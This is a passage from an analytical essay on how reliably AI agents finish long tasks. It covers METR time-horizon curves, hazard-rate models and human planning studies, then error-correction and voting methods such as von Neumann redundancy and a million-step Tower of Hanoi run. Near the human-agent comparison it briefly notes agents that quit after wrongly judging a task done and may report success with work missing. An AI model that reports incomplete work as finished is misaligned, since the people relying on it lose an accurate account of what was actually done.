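S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Each additional period of work of length h halves the chance of success, as each half-life halves the amount of a radioactive substance. This is the multiplication rule p^n with time in place of the number of steps.

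Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Ord also saw the good fit of a constant hazard rate as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from their mistakes. That doesn't follow, because an agent that repaired 99 of every 100 errors could also have a constant hazard rate, only a much lower one.

The constant-hazard curve has one parameter to fit, while METR's has two. Unlike METR's, it therefore predicts that every agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord judged by eye that the two curves fitted about equally well, and asked for a proper statistical comparison.

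### A hazard rate that falls

Hamilton (2026) took this up on a personal blog in January 2026, using a Weibull curve. This is a standard tool of survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. It adds one number, the shape parameter k, to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's curve. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises during the task, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls. At k = 0.6, for instance, it drops by about 24% each time the length of completed work doubles.

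Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord was persuaded because k was below 1 for every model, by more than chance would explain. Ord didn't find the better fit decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

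The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours. One of the curves is METR's logistic curve with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope.

| Curve | Success on a 1-hour task | Success on a 16-hour task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 84% | 6% | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 36 minutes | 12 seconds |
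| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 66% | 31% | 11 minutes | 0.15 seconds |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 80% | 20% | 60 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

Sixteen hours is four times the horizon, so at a constant rate success halves four times, to 6%. At k = 0.6, (16/4)^0.6 is 2.3, so success halves only 2.3 times, to 20%. A lower k therefore means higher success on tasks longer than the horizon and lower success on shorter ones.

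The 99% horizon comes from setting S(t) to 0.99 and solving for t, which gives

99% horizon = h × 0.0145^(1/k)

At k = 1 that is about one seventieth of four hours, and at k = 0.6 it is less than a thousandth. The 0.15 seconds for k = 0.37 is hard to take literally and is better read as a warning about using the formula so far from the middle of the curve.

### Why the 99% horizon is unknown

The logistic curve and the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predict the same success rate for a 16-hour task and similar rates for a one-hour task, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twelve, so results near the 50% horizon can't show which curve is right. Hamilton compared the two on 14 AI models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) fitted both curves with one family of tasks left out at a time, and they predicted the missing results about equally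 well. Ord calculated that the 99% horizons from the Weibull fits were a twentieth of those from the logistic fits. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but regards 99% horizons as "deeply uncertain".

Measuring a 99% success rate by counting failures on short tasks requires many tasks, because even 300 produce only about three failures. METR estimates that it would need roughly 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, more for one range than it now has in total. Almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% had a broken scoring program, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks.

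A few unexpected failures on easy tasks can also move the whole curve. One example in METR's note is Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. When METR changed the data to show the model passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. A logistic curve gives almost no chance of failure on very easy tasks, so fitting the failures that did occur makes the whole curve shallower. Without them the curve was steeper, which nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours, but made it cross 50% at a shorter task length.

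Researchers disagree even about 80% horizons. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gave an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. The second figure is lower because hard tasks reduce the success rate more than easy ones can raise it. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

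METR's staff replied that their curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, because it uses every run at every task, and Moss accepted that the post had misdescribed their method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician guessed that Moss had mistaken errors in METR's estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. The 80% horizon depends a good deal on the statistical model, and the 99% horizon depends almost entirely on it.

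The data are also thin for long tasks. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans widened the confidence intervals by a further 14%.

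Estimates of k for individual models are even noisier. In METR's comparison, a logistic curve with the same slope for every agent best predicted the missing results. Giving each agent its own slope made the predictions worse, so a k of 0.6 for one model and 0.8 for another is weak evidence of a real difference. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low, human-like k, because its 50% horizon was very long and its 80% horizon unremarkable. Ord was "pretty puzzled" to find that its k was similar to that of other models.

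### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Hamilton took a k below 1 as a sign that models get better as a task goes on. If an agent that had got through the first few hours were unlikely to fail later, long plans would be more reliable. But METR's data show only whether a run passed, not when it went wrong. Estimating the risk in the fourth hour of work therefore means comparing four-hour tasks with a different set of three-hour tasks.

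A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate appear to fall even when it is constant in every run. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a 95% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one, and neither figure changes as the task goes on.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent risk in the last hour |
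|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 hours | 90% | 9% | 49.6% | 20.6% |
| 3 hours | 86% | 3% | 44.2% | 10.9% |
| 4 hours | 81% | 1% | 41.1% | 7.0% |

The agent succeeds on 625 of every 1,000 one-hour tasks and 496 of every 1,000 two-hour tasks. Half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent gets no steadier as it works on either kind. The hard tasks mostly fail early, so nearly all its successes on longer tasks come from the easy half. Someone who assumed that all tasks were alike would conclude that the agent's failure rate falls as it works, from about a fifth of the surviving runs in the second hour to only 7% in the fourth. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and four-hour results has a k of about 0.46, which also indicates a falling failure rate.

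Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. It also weakens the reason for Ord's change of mind. All the models attempted the same tasks, so if those tasks vary in difficulty, k will tend to be below 1 for every model. Finding k below 1 for every model is therefore strong evidence that success on METR's tasks falls more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict, but much weaker evidence about what happens within a run.

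There is good evidence that an agent's chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. Tasks near GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes split roughly evenly between those it always passed, those it always failed and those with mixed results. If it had a 50% chance on each of these tasks, it would have passed all six runs on only 1.6% of them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models and all 228 tasks. An agent's runs at a given task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that the fitted curves predicted if the runs were independent.

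Are the differences between tasks large enough to explain the measured curves? A simple calculation suggests that they are. Give every task its own constant hazard rate, and let the rates follow an exponential distribution, in which low rates are common and very high ones rare. The average success rate then works out at exactly

1 / (1 + t/h)

which is METR's logistic curve with β = 1. For tasks as long as the horizon, this model predicts that six runs will all succeed on one task in seven and all fail on another one in seven. GPT-5's results were more lopsided than that, with about a third of tasks at each extreme. Differences as large as these could flatten the curve by more than the calculation requires, even if the hazard rate never fell during any run.

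Errors in the task lengths also make the curve look flatter than it would with exact lengths. According to METR's note, 80% of individual people's times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' own estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks labelled as four hours long are therefore really one-hour tasks, and agents do better on them than the label suggests.

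Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a flexible curve to the data, and it was nearly flat between two minutes and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute ones, although tasks outside this range did get harder with length. This is probably because the tasks METR happened to choose in this range are about equally hard for AI. The flat stretch makes little sense as a hazard rate, since it would mean that an agent that survives the first two minutes of a run is almost safe for the next 28, after which the risk of failure rises again.

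### How this fits with self-conditioning

A falling hazard rate is compatible with the evidence that a model makes more errors once its own errors are in its context. This self-conditioning happens within a run, while the hazard rates here come from comparing tasks.

Suppose that, in the example of easy and hard tasks, every run gets riskier as it goes on. On easy tasks the chance of failing is 5% in the first hour, then 6%, 7% and 8%. On hard tasks it starts at 70% and rises to 75%, 80% and 85%. The agent now succeeds on 62.5% of one-hour tasks, 48.4% of two-hour tasks, 42.3% of three-hour tasks and 38.3% of four-hour tasks. The hourly risk calculated from these averages still falls, from 37.5% in the first hour to about 9% in the fourth, even though the risk rises on both kinds of task.

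Keeping every step equally difficult removes this problem. In the running-sum experiment, every turn was the same kind of addition, and accuracy fell as the turns went by. This suggests that the risk of error rose, since there was no mix of easy and hard tasks to explain the fall. It doesn't prove that risk also rises in long software tasks, where an agent can become familiar with a program as it works and may face the hardest decisions early. To find out, researchers would need to record when each run went wrong, or build the same task in several lengths.

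An agent's record on similar work can be more informative than the length of the job. For example, if GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, its chance of success on an untried task drawn from all three groups is 50%. Its chance on a second attempt at the same task is 83% if the first succeeded and 17% if it failed.

The same arithmetic applies to a plan of four jobs of this length. If the jobs are so alike that the agent has the same chance of success on each, it completes all four 35% of the time, because a third of the time it can reliably do all of them. If the jobs are unrelated, it completes all four only 6% of the time, as the multiplication rule predicts. A long plan with varied parts may therefore fail more often than a k of 0.6 suggests.

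The low k for people is ambiguous for the same reason, and also because METR's curve for people combines the results of many individuals, whereas each AI model has its own curve. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would reduce that to 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Hamilton suggests that people are better than AI models at correcting their errors. But Ord pointed out in 2025 that if some people are more able than others, the combined hazard rate will fall even if each person's is constant. The mix of strong and weak workers, along with the mix of easy and hard tasks, could account for part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6.

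## How people fare on long plans

People expect too much of their plans, but they finish many of them, late or over budget. In METR's data, people's chance of completing a task also seems to fall more slowly than an AI agent's as tasks get longer. That comparison depends on the behavior of METR's paid testers, who sometimes had good reasons to give up.

### Judging a plan in advance

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the choices in their 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty*. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although their chance of success was 0.9^7, or 48%, compared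 with 50% for the single draw.

People made the opposite error when one success was enough. They preferred the even bet to drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10% were red, although the chance of doing so was 52%. Bar-Hillel concluded that when people estimate the chance of a compound event, they stay too close to the chance of its parts. The gambles show the direction of this error better than its size, since someone who makes the wrong choice may have misjudged the chance by only two percentage points.

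This looks like the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which listing the stages of an outcome makes it seem too unlikely. But Bar-Hillel's participants judged a whole series by feel, while Nate Silver multiplied six guessed probabilities. A manager who feels nearly certain of each of twenty steps may also feel nearly certain of the whole plan.

People are also too optimistic about how long their own work will take. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy. People believe a project will go as planned even though they know most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses, then checked when they did. In two later studies, students predicted when they would finish schoolwork and jobs such as mending a bicycle, and later reported when they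 had finished.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% | not asked |
| Schoolwork | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% | 74% |
| Other jobs | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% | 70% |
| Schoolwork, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% | 84% |

The averages make the students' predictions look more accurate than they were, because they exclude work that was still unfinished when the researchers stopped checking. Four of the 37 theses were still unfinished two semesters later. The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half had finished by then. Their predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer usually did.

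Someone who pictures a plan going well is considering only one way it could go. In the thinking-aloud study, 71% of the students' thoughts were about how they would do the work, 7% were about their past projects, and only 3% were about what might go wrong.

One remedy is to start from similar projects instead of from the plan. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes collecting a sample of comparable projects, working out how their results were distributed, and seeing where the new one is likely to fall. In another of their studies, Buehler and colleagues told students to connect their past experience with their prediction, and the optimism disappeared. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking an experienced outsider, who it says will be less optimistic and much more accurate. The claim about optimism fits what Buehler and colleagues found, but the claim about accuracy may not,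 because their observers overestimated how long other students would take.

### Large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg has collected the results of more than 16,000 large projects, including railways, dams and computer systems. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that 47.9% kept to their budget, 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% kept to both and delivered the promised benefits.

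A project can miss all three targets and still produce something useful, so these figures are not failure rates, though they are often quoted that way. The Sydney Opera House, one of Buehler and colleagues' examples, was supposed to open in 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. METR would score an agent on whether the building worked, regardless of whether the agent had predicted the cost.

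The figures also don't separate bad forecasts from bad execution. If a railway takes ten years instead of six, the builders may have worked badly, or six years may never have been possible. A project's backers may also deliberately understate its cost to win approval. The thesis students had no such motive, so their results are better evidence of misjudgement, though on a much smaller scale.

### How often people slip

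Human reliability analysis is the branch of engineering that estimates how often people make mistakes in jobs such as running a power station. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for nuclear plants gives the chance that an operator will skip a given step of a written procedure that has more than ten. The last column below applies the multiplication rule to 30 steps, assuming that omissions are independent and nobody corrects them.

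| How the operator uses the procedure | Chance of omitting a step | Chance of omitting none of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks off each step | 0.3% | 91% |
| Follows it without ticking off steps | 1% | 74% |
| Has it available but doesn't use it | 5% | 21% |

Swain and Guttmann had only limited records, so they based many of their figures on expert judgement and allowed for the figures being off by a factor of three to five either way. Another method, published by Jeremy Williams in 1986, puts the error rate at 2% for quick routine work that needs little skill, and at 0.04% for a highly practised task done by a motivated expert with time to correct mistakes.

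If a person made errors on 2% of steps and corrected none, they would have an even chance of getting through 34 steps without an error. People do much longer jobs every day, mostly because they notice errors and fix them. A cook who reaches for the sugar instead of the salt will often see the label in time. Other people catch errors too. Swain and Guttmann assumed that someone who checks routine work against written materials misses one error in ten. Such a check would cut a 1% error rate to 0.1%, and raise the chance of completing 30 steps correctly from 74% to 97%.

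This works better for execution than for planning. The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), distinguished slips, where people don't do what they meant to do, from mistakes, where they do what they meant to but the plan was wrong. People often notice a slip because the result isn't what they expected. After a mistake, each step can go as expected until the plan fails, as when a cook correctly follows the wrong recipe.

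### Plans that people leave unfinished

The success of a long plan also depends on how much of it people fix in advance. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people typically make partial plans, settling on a goal and a few main steps and leaving the details until later. Someone who decides in March to visit a friend in July may book the train in June and choose what to pack the night before. In his view, people plan this way because they have limited time to think and can't foresee everything, but still need to settle some things early to coordinate with others and with their own later plans.

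A partial plan leaves some steps open, whereas replanning replaces steps already chosen. A traveller who hasn't chosen a train has nothing to replace if the timetable changes. Suppose a choice made months ahead has a 5% chance of turning out wrong, and one made at the last moment a 1% chance. A twenty-step plan then works 36% of the time if every step is chosen months ahead, and 67% of the time if only five are and the other fifteen are left until the last moment.

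But some steps can't wait, and a traveller who books too late may find the train full. Bratman therefore held that people must fill in the details of a plan in time to carry it out. They also shouldn't reconsider the plan at every opportunity, or they would lose the benefit of having decided.

Checklists help with the steps people plan in advance. In Swain and Guttmann's figures, ticking off each step cuts omissions by about two-thirds. A checklist can't help with a step nobody thought to include, so it prevents mistakes in carrying out a plan more than mistakes in the plan itself.

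Deadlines help people finish even when their predictions are poor. In the second of Buehler and colleagues' studies, 62 students had a deadline for their schoolwork. Only 39% finished by the time they had predicted, but 81% met the deadline. On average, they expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, and their deadline was 12.9 days away. The average gap between prediction and deadline was a week, so most students could badly underestimate how long they would take and still finish on time.

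Organisations also use written plans and other people to keep long projects on track. Cotra notes that a month-long software project may go better if someone writes a document explaining how the pieces fit together, or splits the work into tickets so that nobody loses track of what remains. A project of several years will usually have milestones, where people can catch problems while there is still time to deal with them. METR's tests included none of these supports, so its human results describe people working without most of what they rely on in long projects.

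### Who METR's testers were

For their original study, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR's own employees did the tasks that take less than a minute, and succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. Outside professionals did nearly all the longer tasks, on which 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Most of these professionals had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating.

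METR paid the professionals for up to eight hours per task. Their 50% time horizon was about an hour and a half, whereas it would have been about eight hours if they could do any task that fitted into the time. Kwa and colleagues consider the measured figure artificially low. The bonuses made it worthwhile to guess quickly, or to give up on a difficult task and move on to one that was more likely to pay. Other people lacked the right expertise, and some stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

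The people who attempted METR's tasks were new to the code they were working on. To see how much this mattered, METR gave some outside professionals real problems in its own software that its staff had already solved. One problem took a staff member five minutes and an outsider 81 minutes. Another took a staff member 20 minutes, while an outsider spent 113 minutes on it and produced a fix that still needed changes. Overall, the staff were between 5 and 18 times faster. Human success on METR's tasks is therefore closer to what a contractor would achieve on the first day than to what someone who knows the project would.

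Evidence about the longest tasks is scarce. METR's January 2026 set of 228 tasks included 31 of eight hours or more, but METR had human times for only five of those, and the other 26 lengths were estimates, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. One person who wrote a task for METR distrusts the estimates for it because METR put the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at ten (*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, updated METR's measurements. The update added tasks estimated to take people far longer still, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

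### What the failed attempts change

METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so if one person finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after six, METR records the task's length as two hours. But the second attempt is evidence that the task can take more than six hours, and a researcher using survival analysis would count it as an unknown completion time above six hours. METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and it acknowledges that including them would make the measured lengths longer.

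When ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts in a reanalysis in November 2026, AI models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A two-hour horizon would become roughly two and a half to three hours. The models' results stay the same in this calculation, but the tasks they completed now count as longer. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so including the failed attempts affects estimates of how long a task an agent can do today much more than estimates of how fast that is changing.

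Counting failed attempts could also change the shape of the human curve. Suppose two tasks each have a measured length of two hours. Everybody completes the first, but four out of five people give up on the second after five hours. METR's method treats this as a low success rate on a two-hour task. Counting the failures would move the second task to a longer length, where a low success rate is less surprising. If there are many such tasks, human success falls more steeply with length than it does in METR's data.

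### Whether human success really falls more slowly

In METR's data, the shape parameter k is about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models. People giving up could produce a difference this large, even if they gave up equally often on short and long tasks. Suppose people would complete 95% of 15-minute tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks if they never gave up. A Weibull curve through those two points has a k of 0.91. If a quarter of the attempts that would have succeeded end early because the tester leaves for another task, measured success falls to 71% and 22.5%, and k falls to 0.43, although the people are just as capable.

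METR's task assignments could also have flattened the curve. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, human success on long tasks would look better than if everyone had attempted every task. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Other weaknesses have the opposite effect. People probably give up more often on long tasks, where quitting frees more time for other paid work. The eight-hour limit also rules out anyone who would have succeeded in ten hours, but it can't affect a half-hour task. Correcting for either would raise human success mostly on long tasks, so success would decline even more slowly than measured.

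*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* shows how much these corrections matter. It compares the fitted curves for people and AI models, and estimates that people succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks. GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, and less reliable on longer ones. Because the testers may have been poorly motivated, the essay repeats its calculations with human success on 16-hour tasks set at 50% and at 80%. Both figures are guesses. Neither is absurd, but they imply very different levels of human reliability.

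Extending the measured curve much further gives people about a 3% chance of completing a month-long task. That seems too low for ordinary month-long projects. The essay suggests that METR's tasks may get harder as they get longer, so a month-long one would be more like proving a difficult theorem than doing a month of routine programming.

The comparison became even less stable with Claude Opus 4.5, whose curve was almost as shallow as the testers'. The point where two nearly parallel curves cross depends on tiny differences between them. Here it was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, which gave *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* its title. That figure is not a reliable forecast of what Claude can do. On Ord's Weibull curve, the model's k was unremarkable, so even the claim that its success rate falls as slowly as people's depends on the method.

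Human success plausibly falls more slowly as tasks get longer, because people correct so many of their mistakes as they go. But METR's human data support this only weakly. People giving up could by itself explain most of the measured difference, and other flaws in the data could be hiding a larger difference. A better test would give the same people tasks of every length, pay them enough to keep going, and record when and why they stopped.

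### Causes that people and agents share

Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found that it abandoned the task prematurely in 16, planned or chose tools poorly in six, and reasoned incorrectly in seven. People fail in all these ways too. They also leave out steps, as Claude 4 Sonnet did when it failed to upload the images, and struggle with unfamiliar code. On METR's own software problems, the AI agents did about as well as expected from the outsiders' times, but worse than expected from the staff's times.

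However, testers and agents stop for different reasons. A tester may leave because another task pays better, and paying testers to persist could fix that. Agents have no such incentive, and some stop because they wrongly judge the task to be finished.

Older models were especially prone to repeating an action that had just failed. This accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only two of 32 by o1. A person may also try a stuck door twice, but will usually soon look for another way in. Self-conditioning also has no exact human counterpart. Tired or discouraged people can make one error after another, but they can recover by taking a break. An agent that resumes after a break with the same context still has its old errors in its input.

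Delays are a bigger problem for people than for agents, because people get interrupted, fall ill, forget what they decided last month and run out of paid hours. An agent can usually finish much sooner, so it typically fails by producing a wrong result rather than a late one. People and agents are therefore hard to compare on a single scale, since a person's late work may still be complete, while an agent may report success with part of the work missing.

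## Checking, repair and redundancy

An AI agent that corrects its mistakes, as people do, can finish much longer plans than its step error rate suggests. Suppose each step goes wrong with chance e, and the agent or a separate checker catches and repairs a share r of the errors before they do any harm. The errors that matter then occur at a lower rate:

effective error rate = e(1 − r)

The table applies this to a plan of 500 steps with a step error rate of 1%.

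| Share of errors repaired | Effective error rate | Success over 500 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 0.5% | 8% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 0.1% | 61% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 0.01% | 95% | 6,931 steps |

Repairing 90% of errors has the same effect as cutting each step's error rate tenfold. Swain and Guttmann assumed the same rate for a person who checks routine work against written materials. Agents working alone may repair far fewer errors. The model that practised tool use through reinforcement learning corrected 41% of its failed tool calls, and a repair rate of 41% would raise the plan's chance of success to only 5%. A second check helps a great deal if it misses different errors from the first. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99%.

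Checkers also raise false alarms. If one wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, it will produce about 25 false alarms over the 500 steps and only four or five real ones. Their cost depends on what the agent does next. An agent that redoes each flagged step from scratch until it passes needs about 6% more attempts, and the plan still succeeds 59% of the time. An agent that edits the flagged work may break something that was right. If f is the share of correct steps flagged and b is the chance that editing a correct step spoils it, then

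effective error rate = e(1 − r) + (1 − e) × f × b

With f at 5% and b at 2%, the effective rate roughly doubles to 0.2%, and the plan's chance of success falls from 61% to 37%. With both at 10%, the agent makes slightly more errors than it would without checking.

### Two watchmakers

Another way to protect a long job is to limit how much work each failure destroys. The economist Herbert Simon illustrated this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies, and when the phone rings he loses only the one he is working on.

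Simon assumed a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added. Tempus then finishes 44 watches per million attempts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten assemblies. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch to Tempus's one, but Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly and loses 20 times as much work at each interruption. Simon concluded that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

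The exact figure is nearer 2,000. If every part is added without interruption with chance q, the average number of parts a watchmaker must add to finish an assembly of n parts is

(q^(−n) − 1) / (1 − q)

This comes to 2.3 million for Tempus and about 1,170 in total for Hora's 111 assemblies. As a shortcut, Simon counted each of Hora's attempts as about five parts' work, although most run to the full ten.

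Hora is interrupted as often per part as Tempus. An agent can copy his method by saving finished pieces of work, so that a failure sends it back to the last good piece instead of to the beginning. But many errors are easier to miss than a phone call. If Hora fits a faulty wheel without noticing, it becomes part of a stable assembly. An agent therefore needs to check each piece before saving it.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

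The mathematician John von Neumann asked how a computer could work reliably if each of its parts sometimes failed at random. His answer, in lectures that he gave in 1952 and published in 1956, was to have several parts do the same job and take a vote. As von Neumann (1952) showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, if three copies are each wrong with independent chance η, the majority is wrong with chance

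3η² − 2η³

Voting, like having backups, works much better on each step than on whole runs. Three copies of a 500-step run with a step error rate of η = 1% would each be right 0.7% of the time, so a vote at the end would almost never include two correct answers. With a perfect vote after every step, the step error rate falls to about 0.03% and the run succeeds 86% of the time.

Vote counters fail too. If the counter fails with chance ε, the result is wrong with chance

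ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

so the output can never be more reliable than the last part that handles it. If ε is one sixth or more, repeated voting drives the machine towards a coin toss.

Von Neumann's first design was impractical because it tripled the number of parts for every operation in a sequence. A calculation 160 operations deep would have needed more parts than the number of electrons then thought to be in the universe. His second design carried every signal on a bundle of wires, which counted as a yes if at least 93% of them were active and a no if at most 7% were. After each operation, a further layer of parts brought the wires closer to agreement, so that small errors didn't build up.

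When parts failed 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires gave a wrong or unclear signal about 3% of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 did so only a few times in ten billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 wires per bundle to run for eight hours between errors. A quarter more wires per bundle would make the computer 1,600 times more reliable. If the parts failed more than 1.07% of the time, however, no bundle was large enough to make the signal reliable.

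This was impractical in 1952, but it showed that the number of unreliable parts needed to replace each perfect one rises slowly as a machine grows. Gacs and Reif (1988) describe the result as replacing n perfect parts with a number of unreliable ones proportional to n log n. Von Neumann also required the wires in each bundle to be shuffled at random between stages. He warned that without shuffling, a machine could retain its errors and keep repeating them, much as language models do through self-conditioning.

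### A million moves without an error

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) had reasoning models write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Their success rate collapsed as the number of disks grew. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18% of its attempts with eight disks, which take 255 moves, and its success rate collapsed at nine.

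*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that judging difficulty by the number of moves confuses mechanical execution with problem-solving, since each move in this puzzle is trivial. In a preliminary test, several of the same models were asked to write a short program that prints the moves. They did very well with 15 disks, or 32,767 moves, and used fewer than 5,000 tokens.

Other critics blamed limits on answer length. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens and found that they never ran out, which suggests that the limit wasn't the main problem. But a limit could still affect a model that never reaches it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes models that wrote shorter, incomplete answers to large puzzles, possibly because a full answer looked too long to fit.

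Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens. The model then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so randomness can't be the main explanation either.

A few months later, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed all 1,048,575 moves of the twenty-disk puzzle without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers, and made a separate request for every move. Each request included only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so old mistakes couldn't build up in the model's context and cause new ones. The model returned the next move and the new position.

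The software collected answers for each move until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose an answer is right with chance p, and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the vote with chance

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power s gives the chance of getting all s steps right. If p is 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of solving the twenty-disk puzzle, and a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three.

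If one answer costs c, the cost of the whole task is approximately

c × s × k / (2p − 1)

The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total computation is proportional to s ln s, the same form as in von Neumann's machine. At p = 99.9%, going from a thousand steps to a million raises the necessary lead only from two votes to three. But this works only with small steps, because two lists of 1,000 moves will rarely match in full. At p = 99%, voting on such lists would take more than 10,000 times as much computation as voting on single moves, according to the researchers' formula.

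### What voting needs

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, more voting makes the result worse. The right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a three-vote lead, and only 2% when it needs a ten-vote lead.

Someone also has to find the strategy and divide the task into small enough steps. Meyerson and colleagues did both in advance, so their result is about execution and not planning. They have begun to extend the method so that some agents propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

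The software must be able to tell whether two answers agree. This is easy for a move in a puzzle but harder for prose, because two good paragraphs on the same subject will almost never be identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether answers are equivalent, though it would also make errors.

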